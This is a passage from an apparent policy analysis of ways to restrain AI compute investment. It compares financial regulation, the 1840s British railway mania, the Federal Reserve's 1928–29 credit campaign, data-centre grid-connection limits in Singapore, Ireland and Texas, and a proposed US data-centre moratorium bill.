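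In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), thought an AI bust would probably not cause a systemic crisis, because firms were not financing the investment with debt. The IMF was concerned instead about the growing vulnerability of some US funds to high-yield securities, according to Continuum Economics. The Fed's figures have since weakened the premise that firms were not borrowing to invest in AI, but the debt is still fairly small. The $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing equals about 3.5% of US GDP, whereas Americans owed more than $10 trillion on their homes in 2007, or about 70% of GDP at the time.

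Barr also calls the debt behind the boom "still-limited", and worries more about investors who have borrowed to buy shares than about losses on loans. Hedge funds' leverage is at its highest since the Fed began collecting the data in 2013. If AI shares fell sharply, these funds might have to sell at once, which would push prices down further and force more sales. Limiting what banks lend to hedge funds would address this risk directly, without making data centres more expensive to build.

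The Bank of England saw similar dangers in its December 2025 report. It expected more than $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years, and warned that closer links between AI firms and credit markets could increase losses on loans if asset prices fell, as Sada El-Balad's *بنك إنجلترا يحذر من تقييمات مرتفعة لأسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي وتزايد الديون* (2025) reports. Investors had already noticed some risks, and the yearly cost of insuring $100 million of Oracle's debt had risen from less than $400,000 at the end of July to about $1.2 million.

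The warning didn't lead the Bank to restrict AI lending. In the same month, its Financial Policy Committee lowered its estimate of the capital that British banks need from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. In *Promoting innovation while guarding against financial stability risks*, Kroszner, a member of that committee, says supervisors facing a new financial risk should first understand what the innovation is worth, then weigh its benefits against the dangers from leverage, liquidity and interconnection, and only then decide whether to respond. He also asks them to look out for unintended consequences, giving the example of private credit, which grew partly because of stricter bank rules after the 2008 crisis.

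The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because banks can build up capital in good years without anyone deciding whether AI is a bubble. The Bank of England kept its countercyclical buffer at 2% in December 2025, and it can release that capital if lenders get into trouble, as it did with a smaller buffer in March 2020. The Fed's buffer is at zero, so it would have nothing to release. On the evidence so far, the case for raising the buffer early is stronger than any case for raising interest rates, because a mistake would do little harm.

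However, it would do almost nothing to slow the training of new models. In a crash it might even speed training up, because banks that could still afford to lend would help the stronger data centre owners refinance and finish their buildings.

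## Two earlier attempts to restrain a boom

In Britain in the 1840s and the United States in the late 1920s, officials thought a boom had gone too far and had some power to slow it, but both booms ended in a crash. The British examined railway projects one by one and made them more expensive to propose, while the Americans tried to cut off credit to people buying shares.

### Lord Dalhousie's railway board

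A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament, because only an Act could force landowners along the route to sell. Companies had to submit their plans by 30 November for the session that began early the next year. Applications rose from 63 in 1843 to 199 in 1844 (Campbell and Turner, 2012, *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*).

In early 1844, a House of Commons committee under William Gladstone, who ran the Board of Trade, predicted a very great extension of the railways and recommended that officials examine each scheme before Parliament did. The government gave the job to a board of five, headed by Lord Dalhousie. In February 1845, he told the House of Lords that the board had to say whether there were public reasons against a line, and which of two competing lines would serve the public better, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's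 debates. Its duties did not include limiting the total mileage or cost, so it could have carried them out perfectly while the boom continued.

The board announced its decisions before publishing its reasons, so each decision was valuable news for share traders. Thomas Wakley, an MP, told the Commons that one man had made £40,000 in a day and that people in the City of London suspected leaks. He called the board a "secret tribunal", according to Hansard. He offered no proof, and Dalhousie replied that the only member who had owned railway shares had sold them three months before the board began examining schemes.

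The prime minister, Robert Peel, insisted that the government was neutral and that Parliament could ignore the board's advice. About a quarter of MPs invested in railway shares during the boom.

In July 1845, Dalhousie announced that the board would stop judging the merits of schemes. According to his account in Hansard's *Railways and the Board of Trade*, the board had reported on 247 schemes with nearly 8,000 miles of track. The Commons had decided 151 of them, agreeing with the board in 123 cases and departing from its opinion in 15. The figures don't account for the other 13, but they suggest that MPs usually agreed with the board about particular lines. MPs objected mainly to a government department having so much influence over Parliament's decisions. Lord Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor, also thought that the board encouraged gambling and could not have enough information to judge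 the schemes.

The government gave up this screening at almost exactly the wrong time. Share prices peaked that summer, and promoters had submitted 562 applications by the next deadline, in November, by Campbell and Turner's count. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives a figure of about 800. Ministers proposed a new railway board in 1846 (Hansard, *Railway legislation*), but the session was nearly over.

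### A higher deposit

Parliament also required promoters to deposit part of a line's cost before they applied. It had cut the deposit from 10% to 5% shortly before the boom. Hansard's *Standing orders railroads* records an earlier complaint that the 10% deposit stopped good projects as well as bad ones.

On 29 July 1845, the Commons restored the 10% deposit. The deposit applied to three-quarters of the estimated cost, so the promoters of a £1 million line had to find £75,000. Companies that had registered earlier still paid the old rate. Lord Granville Somerset said that a rule of this kind was necessary "to stop the mania for speculating in railway shares", according to Hansard. Opponents objected that the rule gave existing railways an unfair advantage over new ones.

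Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that small deposits amplified the boom, because investors could buy a new railway share for a fraction of its full price and pay the rest later in instalments known as calls. Someone who paid £5 towards a £100 share doubled their money if the share gained £5. With a £10 deposit, the same gain was a return of only 50%, and their savings could cover the deposits on half as many shares.

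But promoters kept applying. They had deposited £3 million in 1845, and Lord John Russell, the opposition leader, said people expected £9 million in 1846, according to Hansard. Since promoters deposited at most 7.5% of a line's cost, £9 million implied at least £120 million of planned railways, nearly three times what companies spent in the busiest year of construction. The deposit may still have deterred some promoters, since at least half of the roughly 1,600 projects announced in 1845 never reached Parliament. However, share prices fell that autumn, interest rates rose and the harvest was poor, so nobody can say how many projects the deposit stopped.

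The deposit also harmed people who had nothing to do with railways. Lenders hoarded cash before the payment date, and merchants struggled to borrow against the bills of exchange (written promises of payment) that financed most trade. The price of government bonds also fell, mainly because investors sold them to fund deposits, according to The Spectator. Several MPs asked the government to accept securities instead of cash. Peel urged the Commons not to relax the rule, and said that any check on railway speculation would cause the public some inconvenience, as Hansard reports.

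### What investors lost and Britain kept

Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, gives the mileage that Parliament authorised each year:

| Session | Miles authorised |
|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 |
| 1844 | 805 |
| 1845 | 2,700 |
| 1846 | 4,538 |
| 1847 | 1,354 |
| 1848 | 371 |

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway when the boom began. Companies had built between 50% and 60% of the newly authorised mileage by 1852. The share is uncertain because Odlyzko's total of "almost 12,000" miles seems to include lines that were already open.

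Construction spending peaked in 1847, a year after the authorisations, at about £44 million, compared with a national government budget of about £50 million. Odlyzko estimates that the same share of the economy in the United States of 2009 would be more than $1 trillion, or about 7% of GDP. That is about twice the yearly average that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for AI.

Railway spending remained high long after investors lost enthusiasm. In 1850, when Parliament authorised just 8 miles of new line, companies still spent more than in any year before 1845. They had already spent so much on unfinished lines that completing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them. Even a severe financial panic in 1847 had little effect on railway investment.

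Share prices fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Odlyzko finds that construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30–40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of the expected 40%. The official forecasts had been for profits of only about 7% of the capital invested, though many investors thought these forecasts too cautious.

Suppose a company planned a £1 million line and expected a yearly profit of £70,000. With running costs at 40% of revenue, it needed revenue of about £117,000. If the line instead cost £1.5 million, revenue was 35% lower, at £76,000, and running costs took half of that, the profit was £38,000. That is a return of 2.5%, less than the return of about 3.2% that an investor could get from government bonds in January 1846.

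Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 investors could have known from public information that the new lines could not earn high returns on average. That October, the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a widely read survey that set out the main reason. Investors largely ignored it, and share prices took three more years to reach their lowest point.

Campbell and Turner used two lists of subscribers to new railways to study who invested. Women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, provided 1.2% of the capital, while merchants provided 31% and directors of established railways 15%. One of the lists leaves out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, but women and clergymen account for only 2% even in the complete list. But subscribers could sell their shares to less experienced people. Among shareholders in the Great Western Railway, women and inexperienced investors were more likely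 than merchants to lose money.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Odlyzko's argument doesn't depend on investors being novices, because experienced merchants can make the same mistake together. Campbell (2012) takes a middle position in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, arguing that investors acted rationally on expectations that were accurate only in the short term. If most of the money came from experienced people, warnings aimed at beginners would have done little to slow the boom.

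Another theory, discussed in *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003), is that wealthy Londoners swindled middle-class investors in the provinces. Campbell and Turner's results count against it, since railway insiders invested a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. Another possible cause Campbell and Turner mention is Parliament's failure to ration schemes, which allowed wasteful competition between lines.

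Experience had also taught investors to distrust warnings. A smaller railway boom had collapsed in the 1830s, and at the end of 1841 a railway newspaper still said that almost any other investment would have paid better. Within a few years the lines were doing well, and *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) counts that boom as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Anyone who had called for a halt in 1837 would have looked foolish by 1844. In the 1840s, most sceptics asked whether Britain had enough money and labour to build the lines, and few questioned the demand from passengers. When construction went ahead, their warnings seemed wrong again.

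The country did better than the shareholders. It kept the lines, and by the early 1860s the more successful companies were earning what investors had hoped for in the 1840s, although profitability fell again from the 1870s. Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the boom benefited the British economy. But when Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put the comforting version of the story to Odlyzko, Turner and another historian of bubbles, William Quinn, they were less optimistic.

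### The Federal Reserve's campaign of 1928–29

In the late 1920s, many Americans bought shares with money borrowed from their brokers. The brokers got much of that money through call loans, which a lender can demand back at any time. Brokers' loans in New York grew from less than $2.5 billion in 1926 to $6.8 billion in early October 1929.

The Federal Reserve first responded by raising interest rates. The New York Reserve Bank raised its discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, several times in 1928, reaching 5% in July. *Arguments in the Negative*, a collection that includes a contemporary defence of the policy, points out that wholesale prices were then stable for months. The Fed therefore had little reason other than the stock market to tighten further.

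Officials disagreed about what to do next. George Harrison, who ran the New York bank, wanted to raise the rate again. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington preferred what it called direct action. It told the regional reserve banks to refuse credit to banks that lent to stock speculators, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1929*. The Board hoped to restrain speculators without raising costs for everyone else. It also faced warnings that a higher rate would hurt business and draw gold away from Europe. Officials in New York thought direct action would not work because the Fed could not control where money went once a bank had lent it.

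The Federal Reserve Board publicly warned about speculative credit on 6 February 1929. Over the following months it rejected several requests from the New York Fed to raise its discount rate, and it agreed to 6% only in August.

By then, other lenders had replaced much of the bank credit. The economist Irving Fisher's *The stock market crash* described the "bootleg" loans that companies and wealthy individuals made to brokers. When banks lent less, the interest rate on call loans rose, and a company with spare cash could earn more from lending to brokers than from many of its own projects. By the autumn of 1929, these lenders supplied more than half of the money lent to brokers. The Fed could not refuse them credit, because they had never borrowed from it.

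Direct pressure had some effect on the banks. On 26 March, the call loan rate reached 20%, and the market recovered only after Charles Mitchell of National City Bank offered to lend brokers $25 million in defiance of the Board. But share prices kept rising until early September and crashed at the end of October.

In the crash, the bootleg lenders demanded their money back all at once. The New York Fed bought $160 million of government securities and encouraged banks to borrow from it so that they could take over the loans. The purchase far exceeded what the Fed's investment committee was allowed to buy, according to *The Great Contraction*, by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, but the New York Fed claimed the right to buy for its own account. The Board's campaign had thus moved brokers' borrowing to lenders who were quicker to withdraw their money, and banks had to replace them in the crash.

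### Did the tightening cause the slump?

Friedman and Schwartz thought that the Fed's policy in 1928–29 was too loose to stop the speculation and too tight for healthy economic growth. They put most of the blame for the Great Depression on the Fed's later failure to stop the money supply from falling by about a third between 1929 and 1933.

James Hamilton, an economist who re-examined the period in the 1980s, gave more weight to the earlier tightening. He thought it was severe and began well before the downturn. The timing is consistent with his view, since rates rose through the first half of 1928 and output peaked in August 1929. The increase to 6% came that same month, too late to have caused the downturn. Some historians add that the long quarrel between Washington and New York left businesses unsure about future policy, which may have reduced spending.

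Fisher drew nearly the opposite lesson in *The stock market crash*, where he complained that the Board had hesitated through the spring and summer and claimed that business could have withstood a firm policy from the start. His judgment of the boom is questionable, since shortly before the crash he had said that share prices stood on a permanently high plateau. His claim is also hard to test, because nobody knows how high the rate would have had to go. Speculators were willing to pay up to 20% for call loans, so an increase from 5% to 6% might not have deterred many of them.

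The most plausible reading is that tight credit helped start an ordinary recession and later mistakes turned it into a depression. That is still a serious warning for a central bank thinking about AI, because the Fed slowed the rest of the economy before it slowed the stock market.

### What carries over to AI compute

The failure of direct pressure in 1929 is probably the closest parallel to the AI boom. When banks held back, companies with spare cash lent to brokers instead. Today, chip makers and hyperscalers with spare cash invest in AI developers and guarantee other companies' debts. A rule that applied only to banks would miss much of this money, just as the Federal Reserve Board's campaign missed the companies' loans to brokers.

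AI companies' financial commitments resemble those of the railway boom more than they resemble call loans. Lenders could demand repayment of a call loan overnight, but railway shareholders had to keep paying instalments on their shares for years, much as AI companies must pay for leases that have not yet started. After 1846, Parliament authorised far fewer lines, but companies kept building. A government that acted after the hyperscalers had signed their contracts could expect a similar delay before investment slowed.

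A modern government has less power to block data centres than Parliament had to block railways. Every new British railway that had to take land from unwilling owners needed Parliament's approval, so Parliament could have set a yearly limit on mileage and chosen the best schemes within it. A data centre company can usually buy a site from a willing seller, and no single national body has to approve the project. Parliament's experience also shows that the power to refuse projects is of little use unless someone decides how much building is too much.

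The comparison is weakest in the assets a boom leaves behind. Shareholders in the better railways waited about 15 years for the earnings they had expected, and the track lasted long enough to produce them. AI chips don't last that long. Only the building and the power equipment, about a third of the cost of a training campus, would probably last until demand caught up.

The trained models could last much longer than the chips. A developer can copy a model at almost no cost and run it on newer hardware, even if the company that trained it has gone bankrupt. This would reduce the economic loss but would not reassure people who fear what the models can do. Neither episode offers much guidance about that fear, because the officials were trying to prevent financial losses and did not think the railways or the shares were dangerous in themselves.

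## Limits on grid connections in Singapore, Ireland and Texas

No national body has to approve data centres, but most large ones need a connection to the local electricity grid, and usually only one organisation can grant it. A developer applies long before it needs the power. Engineers study whether the grid can carry the extra load, the developer and the grid operator sign a contract, and the operator gives permission to switch the data centre on once the building is ready. An official who can delay any of these steps can leave a finished data centre without electricity.

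Concerns about power supplies led Singapore and Ireland to restrict data centres before ChatGPT existed. Neither government was thinking about AI training, but both restrictions are old enough to show what developers do when they can't get a grid connection. Texas paused connections in August 2026, during the AI boom.

### Singapore's halt and Johor's boom

In 2019, Singapore's government, which owns most of the island's land, stopped releasing land for data centres and stopped approving them on existing state land. Data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020, and nearly all of that electricity came from natural gas, so their growth threatened Singapore's climate targets.

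Singapore's data centre capacity kept growing during the halt. In the five years to 2020, officials had approved 14 data centres on industrial state land, with 768 megawatts of IT capacity, and developers continued to build and fill them. The country's total capacity rose from roughly 1 gigawatt around 2021 to more than 1.4 gigawatts by 2024.

In 2022, Singapore's government replaced the halt with a competition. It offered about 60 megawatts and required a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better. It received more than 20 proposals and in July 2023 chose four, from Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance, with a combined capacity of about 80 megawatts. Earlier approvals had averaged about 150 megawatts a year. In 2024 the government promised at least 300 megawatts more, and in December 2025 it opened a second competition for at least 200. Under this system, officials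 first decide how much capacity the country can support and then who gets it, whereas Lord Dalhousie's railway board never had to set a total.

Many developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021 and well over a gigawatt by 2024, according to the market research firm DC Byte, although most of the 2024 total was still planned or under construction. Singapore's halt can't explain all of this growth, because land and electricity are cheaper in Johor, and much of the growth came after 2022, when the AI boom had begun and Singapore was approving sites again. But Singapore was allocating capacity in blocks of tens of megawatts, so a company that wanted hundreds had to look elsewhere. By late 2024, Johor was also rejecting nearly a third of applications.

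The halt let Singapore control how fast demand on its own grid grew, but it probably saved little electricity across the region. Malaysia also burns much more coal than Singapore, so moving the same computing there may well have increased emissions.

### Ireland's bring-your-own-power rule

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021, according to the Central Statistics Office. In November 2021, the energy regulator told grid companies that when a data centre applied for a connection, they should consider whether that part of the grid had spare capacity, whether the site could generate as much power as it used, and whether it would cut its demand when supplies were short. The grid operator, EirGrid, did not expect to connect new data centres before 2028 around Dublin, where most of Ireland's data centres are.

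Yet the data centres' share of electricity rose to 22% in 2024. Their consumption grew from about 4 terawatt-hours in 2021 to nearly 7, so their average draw rose from about 460 to 800 megawatts. Most of the growth presumably came from sites that had signed contracts before the restrictions, a delay like that in the railway boom.

Because of this delay, the restrictions did little to help Ireland's power supply when it was under most strain. EirGrid issued several warnings of tight supply in the early 2020s, and the state arranged about 650 megawatts of emergency generation. Data centres were only part of the problem, as old power stations were breaking down and companies had failed to build some of the new ones they had promised.

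In Ireland, which had no nearby alternative like Johor, some developers applied to the gas network so that they could run their own generators without a grid connection. It is harder to tell how many moved their projects abroad, because companies have little reason to announce sites they have decided not to build.

In December 2025, the regulator replaced the restrictions with a permanent policy. A large new data centre must now have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that match the full capacity it requests from the grid. After a six-year transition, it must also cover at least 80% of its yearly electricity use with new Irish renewable power. The policy protects the grid, but a company must be able to finance the generators or batteries before it can open a data centre.

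### The Texas pause

The property firm Cushman & Wakefield estimates that Texas has about 3.4 gigawatts of data centres in operation and another 4.7 gigawatts under construction, according to Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that supplies most of the state, and the Public Utility Commission supervises it.

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered both bodies to audit every data centre seeking a connection, and said no project could move forward until they had finished. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) attributes the order to requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record peak demand.

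The pause was much narrower in practice. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT said it had authority to stop connections only for data centres that wanted at least 75 megawatts. ERCOT (2026) confirmed in a presentation to the commission on 20 August that it had stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of that size switch on. It also held back the first results of Batch Zero, its new process for studying many large applications together.

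The commission allowed ERCOT to keep processing applications during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), so a project two years from completion may have lost very little time. The audit immediately affected 17 large sites waiting for permission to switch on. Their combined peak demand was 6.6 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). That is about a third of the power of all the sites in Epoch AI's worldwide hub, but the 17 sites would presumably draw that much only when complete, and some of them may be cryptocurrency mines.

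Data centres that generated all their own power were exempt, because they would never connect to ERCOT's grid and so didn't need its approval. Sites in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, which include El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, were also exempt (The National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). The Public Utility Commission regulates electricity in those counties too, but it was unclear how it could stop a data centre there from connecting.

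The audit showed how much information a regulator can get by controlling connections. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that when the commission earlier surveyed 377 data centre firms about their water and power use, only 28 replied. After Abbott made connection conditional on the audit, ERCOT received answers for 433 of 465 projects by 5 November. The new survey has more than 250 questions. The governor's list of required information includes each project's peak electricity use, on-site generation and ownership, but not its chips, customers or the kind of computing it will do.

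Most of the answers will stay confidential. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. By 3 December, the developers of only six projects had indicated they might agree, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then offered to publish only each project's county instead of its exact location.

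### Why 474 gigawatts of requests is not 474 gigawatts of demand

The queue that alarmed Abbott more than doubled in eight months. It stood at about 226 gigawatts in December 2025 (Wang, 2025, *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*). ERCOT was tracking 438 gigawatts by June 2026, and the total passed 474 gigawatts in August.

A rough calculation shows that most of these requests can't be real. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests in August, or 427 gigawatts. Building that much capacity as AI campuses would cost $17.5 trillion, at Van Nieuwerburgh's cost of $41 billion per gigawatt. That is more than half of annual US GDP and over twice what Gartner expects the world to spend on AI infrastructure from 2025 through 2030.

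The queue is so long partly because developers don't know where they will get power first, so they apply at several sites. A company that wants one 500-megawatt campus might apply at four, which puts 2,000 megawatts in the queue for a project that will use 500. Other applicants have land that they hope to sell to a hyperscaler once it has a place in the queue, and may have no customer.

Texas officials knew about the problem. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). A year earlier, the state had passed Senate Bill 6, which requires applicants to show they control their site and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. But a duplicate request in Ohio or Virginia still wouldn't show up in these disclosures.

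Deposits should discourage speculative requests, but they are hard to design. Under a draft Texas rule from last summer, a utility would deduct the costs it had incurred from a withdrawn project's deposit and refund 20% of the rest. If the deposit were $50,000 per megawatt and the utility had incurred no costs, the company with four applications would deposit $25 million for each and lose $60 million by withdrawing three of them.

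Losing the deposits would ruin a speculator with little money. A hyperscaler would lose about 0.3% of the cost of a 500-megawatt campus. Under the earlier payback assumptions, such a campus must bring in about $22 million a day, so the lost deposits equal less than three days of revenue. If the three extra applications got the company connected even a week earlier, they would probably be worth the money.

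The rule could also keep projects in the queue that their owners no longer expect to build. An owner who withdraws gets back only $5 million of each $25 million deposit, and may prefer to wait in case someone buys the project. A National Law Review article predicted that the commission would consider larger refunds for this reason. Full refunds would make it easier to withdraw but would also make it cheap to apply.

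Readiness tests avoid some of this trade-off, because they ask for evidence as well as money. To enter Batch Zero, developers had to submit technical studies and other data by 10 July. ERCOT then sorted the applications provisionally in September. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results:

| ERCOT's classification | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 |
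| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

"Base load" here refers to projects that keep the grid capacity earlier studies allocated to them, as ERCOT (2026) explained in June. The three groups add up to slightly more than the August queue but include far fewer projects, so the two counts must cover somewhat different sets of requests.

The sorting removed about 60% of the requested capacity from the first batch. Even the top category has eight times the capacity of all the data centres operating or under construction in Texas, by Cushman & Wakefield's estimate. Some of it may be for factories and other large users, and some may be due to open years from now, but ERCOT's tests have probably not removed all the speculative requests.

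ERCOT also considered discounting requests by a "realization rate", based on how many earlier projects had opened as planned, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Instead, it decided to plan transmission lines around the projects that qualify for Batch Zero. The rate would be more useful to a government looking for a surge, because it could be used to forecast how much of the requested capacity will be built.

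A proposed standard contract might do more than a deposit to discourage customers from exaggerating their demand. The customer would pay a minimum bill based on the peak demand it had contracted for, whether or not it used the power. ERCOT could reallocate a customer's unused capacity in some circumstances. The commission is taking comments on the draft until 14 December.

### Closing the self-power exemption

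The August pause gave developers a reason to build their own power stations. On 21 September, Abbott ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air and water permits, to stop issuing them to data centres until ERCOT had finished its audit. The agency confirmed the halt in a statement to KERA News. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) points out that the order also covered sites that would never connect to the grid, since gas turbines need air permits. The order could also cover a separate company building a power station for a data centre.

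According to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026), two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered the halt. Some construction permits went through an automated filing system that was still running. The agency later suspended 17 approvals and required paper applications. Abbott's press secretary said that no permits had been approved. The groups' count includes preliminary steps, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the 17 suspensions suggest that the agency had approved at least some permits.

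The Houston Chronicle checked satellite images and state records for 14 projects and found that construction had also continued at six or more of them during the halt, according to Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*. One developer kept building a $10 billion campus in the Panhandle after the agency told it that its permit was suspended. The operators said they had complied, and some said the agency had given them permission to continue.

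Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had gathered enough information, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again (Mesa 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). One of the first permits went to a gas-fired power station for a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX plans to build at Starbase, on the Gulf coast. The station's 35 turbines would produce about 750 megawatts, enough for over 300,000 GPUs by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures.

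The grid pause still appears to be in force, as the National Law Review had found no notice lifting it by 28 November. At the start of December, a large data centre in ERCOT's region could therefore get an environmental permit but apparently not permission to draw power from the grid, while one with its own power station could go ahead. ERCOT expects to finish its audit by 10 December, and the Public Utility Commission will discuss the findings on 17 December.

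### What Hinojosa could change

Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. She has promised a moratorium on "any new permits" until the legislature passes laws on data centres. She wants developers to prove that households won't pay more for power or water, and she wants communities to have a say in where data centres go.

She can do part of this alone. A governor can replace her predecessor's directives and choose who chairs the utility commission and the environmental agency. John Hall, who runs an environmental research centre in Houston, thinks she largely has the authority to extend the moratorium, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). Ending tax breaks or giving communities more control would need approval from the legislature, where Republicans still hold the Senate. They may well cooperate, since 23 senators back a bill to repeal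 the data centres' sales tax exemption. A separate bill with majority support in the Senate would set rules on cooling, water reporting and the grid, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

A moratorium lasting from her first day until 1 September 2027, when new laws would generally take effect, would run for about seven and a half months. Jared Bernstein, a former chair of President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, supports a pause of about that length in The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense*. He argues that AI spending is far ahead of plausible revenue, and that a pause of perhaps six months, and less than a year, could let earnings catch up and make a later crash less damaging. He accepts that construction workers would bear part of the cost.

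His argument depends on companies spending less during the pause, but they might spend the money in another state instead, as some of Singapore's would-be data centres went to Johor. Announcing a moratorium so far ahead could also speed up approvals at first. Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, so a developer with a pending application has a strong incentive to get its permit in the nine weeks between 16 November and her inauguration.

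### How a connection limit affects training compute

Unlike a central bank's credit policies, connection limits can constrain companies that can build a campus without borrowing, such as Alphabet, because these companies still need electricity to run it. The limits also require little or no new legislation. ERCOT stopped approvals on the day Abbott's letter arrived.

The cost of a limit depends heavily on when it takes effect. If a government refuses a connection at the application stage because of a false alarm, the developer loses little beyond time and planning costs. Texas also stopped sites at the last step, when the building was finished or nearly finished. If the computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus lasts five years, each month it sits idle wastes about $93 million, and its owner would try hard to install it somewhere else.

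Training is probably easier to move than most other computing because it can run wherever there is enough power. A company that serves users in Dublin or Singapore, by contrast, may want its chips nearby so that answers arrive quickly. A local limit may therefore push training elsewhere while hospitals and banks compete for the remaining capacity. A national statutory halt would make moving harder, but training could still go abroad.

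None of the three governments tried to separate training from other uses, and they couldn't have done so reliably from electricity use alone. The limit in Texas was also too high to cover every site that could train a frontier model. By the same rough calculation as for Warner's 25-megawatt threshold, a 74-megawatt data centre could do about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than four times the threshold in the main American bills on frontier models.

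Companies that can build their own power stations gain most from these limits. In Texas they could avoid the August pause, and in Ireland only they can now get a large new connection. Kern finds that many of the Texas projects making progress already have their own power and a customer, including a Microsoft data centre that Chevron will supply without using the grid. A smaller developer may lack the money for turbines or the credit to order them years ahead. Like tighter lending, the limits may reduce the number of competitors at the frontier without reducing training much.

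Limits could also raise household electricity bills, at least where data centres pay their full costs. Life:Powered, a group that campaigns for fossil fuels and against subsidies for renewables, argues that large customers help pay for power lines that the grid needs anyway. It cites research in which doubling data centre capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5%, assuming that household demand stayed the same. That effect would disappear if utilities built expensive new lines for data centres that never opened, which is why Texas wants developers to pay for connections in advance.

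Even a permanent limit on electricity would not stop training compute from growing, because owners can replace old chips with more efficient ones. At the growth rates that Epoch AI found for the largest sites, each megawatt supports roughly 40% more computing every year. If that continued and owners kept replacing their chips, a country that froze its data centres' power for three years would have almost three times as much compute at the end.

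## The US bill to halt data centre construction

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban data centre construction across the United States. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sides with the Democrats, introduced it on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June. The moratorium would begin on the day the bill became law, with no end date and no requirement to show first that investment was growing too fast. A developer that can't get a grid connection in Texas can build its own power station or move to another state, but neither option would get around a national ban.

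### Which sites it covers

The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests. The first is that the site is used for the "development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale", though the bill does not define "at scale". The second is that the site has a peak power of more than 20 megawatts and either racks designed to receive at least 20 kilowatts each or cooling systems that bring liquid to the hardware itself. Neighbouring buildings under common control count as one site, so a company could not get under the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt buildings.

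A 15-megawatt AI cluster is too small for the equipment test, so whether the bill covers it would depend on the words "at scale". The cluster could do about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, by the same rough calculation as for Warner's 25-megawatt threshold. That is nine times the EU's threshold, so a court might well decide that the bill covers it. But the owner could reply that the largest AI sites are dozens of times bigger.

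A 50-megawatt site for ordinary cloud services, such as email and databases, is above the bill's power limit, but it is exempt if all its racks are air-cooled and none can receive 20 kilowatts. Because the bill refers to the power delivered to "a single server rack", one row of dense racks might bring the whole site under the bill. The bill might also cover the site if the cloud company runs AI models there for its customers.

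A 500-megawatt training campus easily meets both tests. The racks in Van Nieuwerburgh's example draw about 140 kilowatts each, seven times the limit. If the campus were half built when the bill became law, the builders would have to stop, because construction or upgrading "may not commence or proceed". The bill does not exempt projects that already have permits, and it provides no compensation. A campus already running could keep training models, but its owner could not upgrade it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, mentions only "new AI data center projects", but the bill also covers existing sites.

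The halt's effect would depend heavily on what counts as upgrading, which the bill also leaves undefined. The bill's definition of a data centre includes server racks, so replacing old racks with faster ones probably counts. The halt would then block a way of adding compute that grid limits don't prevent. If a court treated such replacements as maintenance, existing sites could keep adding compute.

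### What would end the halt

Congress would have to pass one or more laws that did all of the following:

- Federal officials would review and approve AI products before their release.
- Government policy would prevent AI from displacing workers, and AI companies would share their wealth with the public.
- New data centres would not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They would receive no subsidies and would create union jobs, and the communities affected could reject them.

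One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

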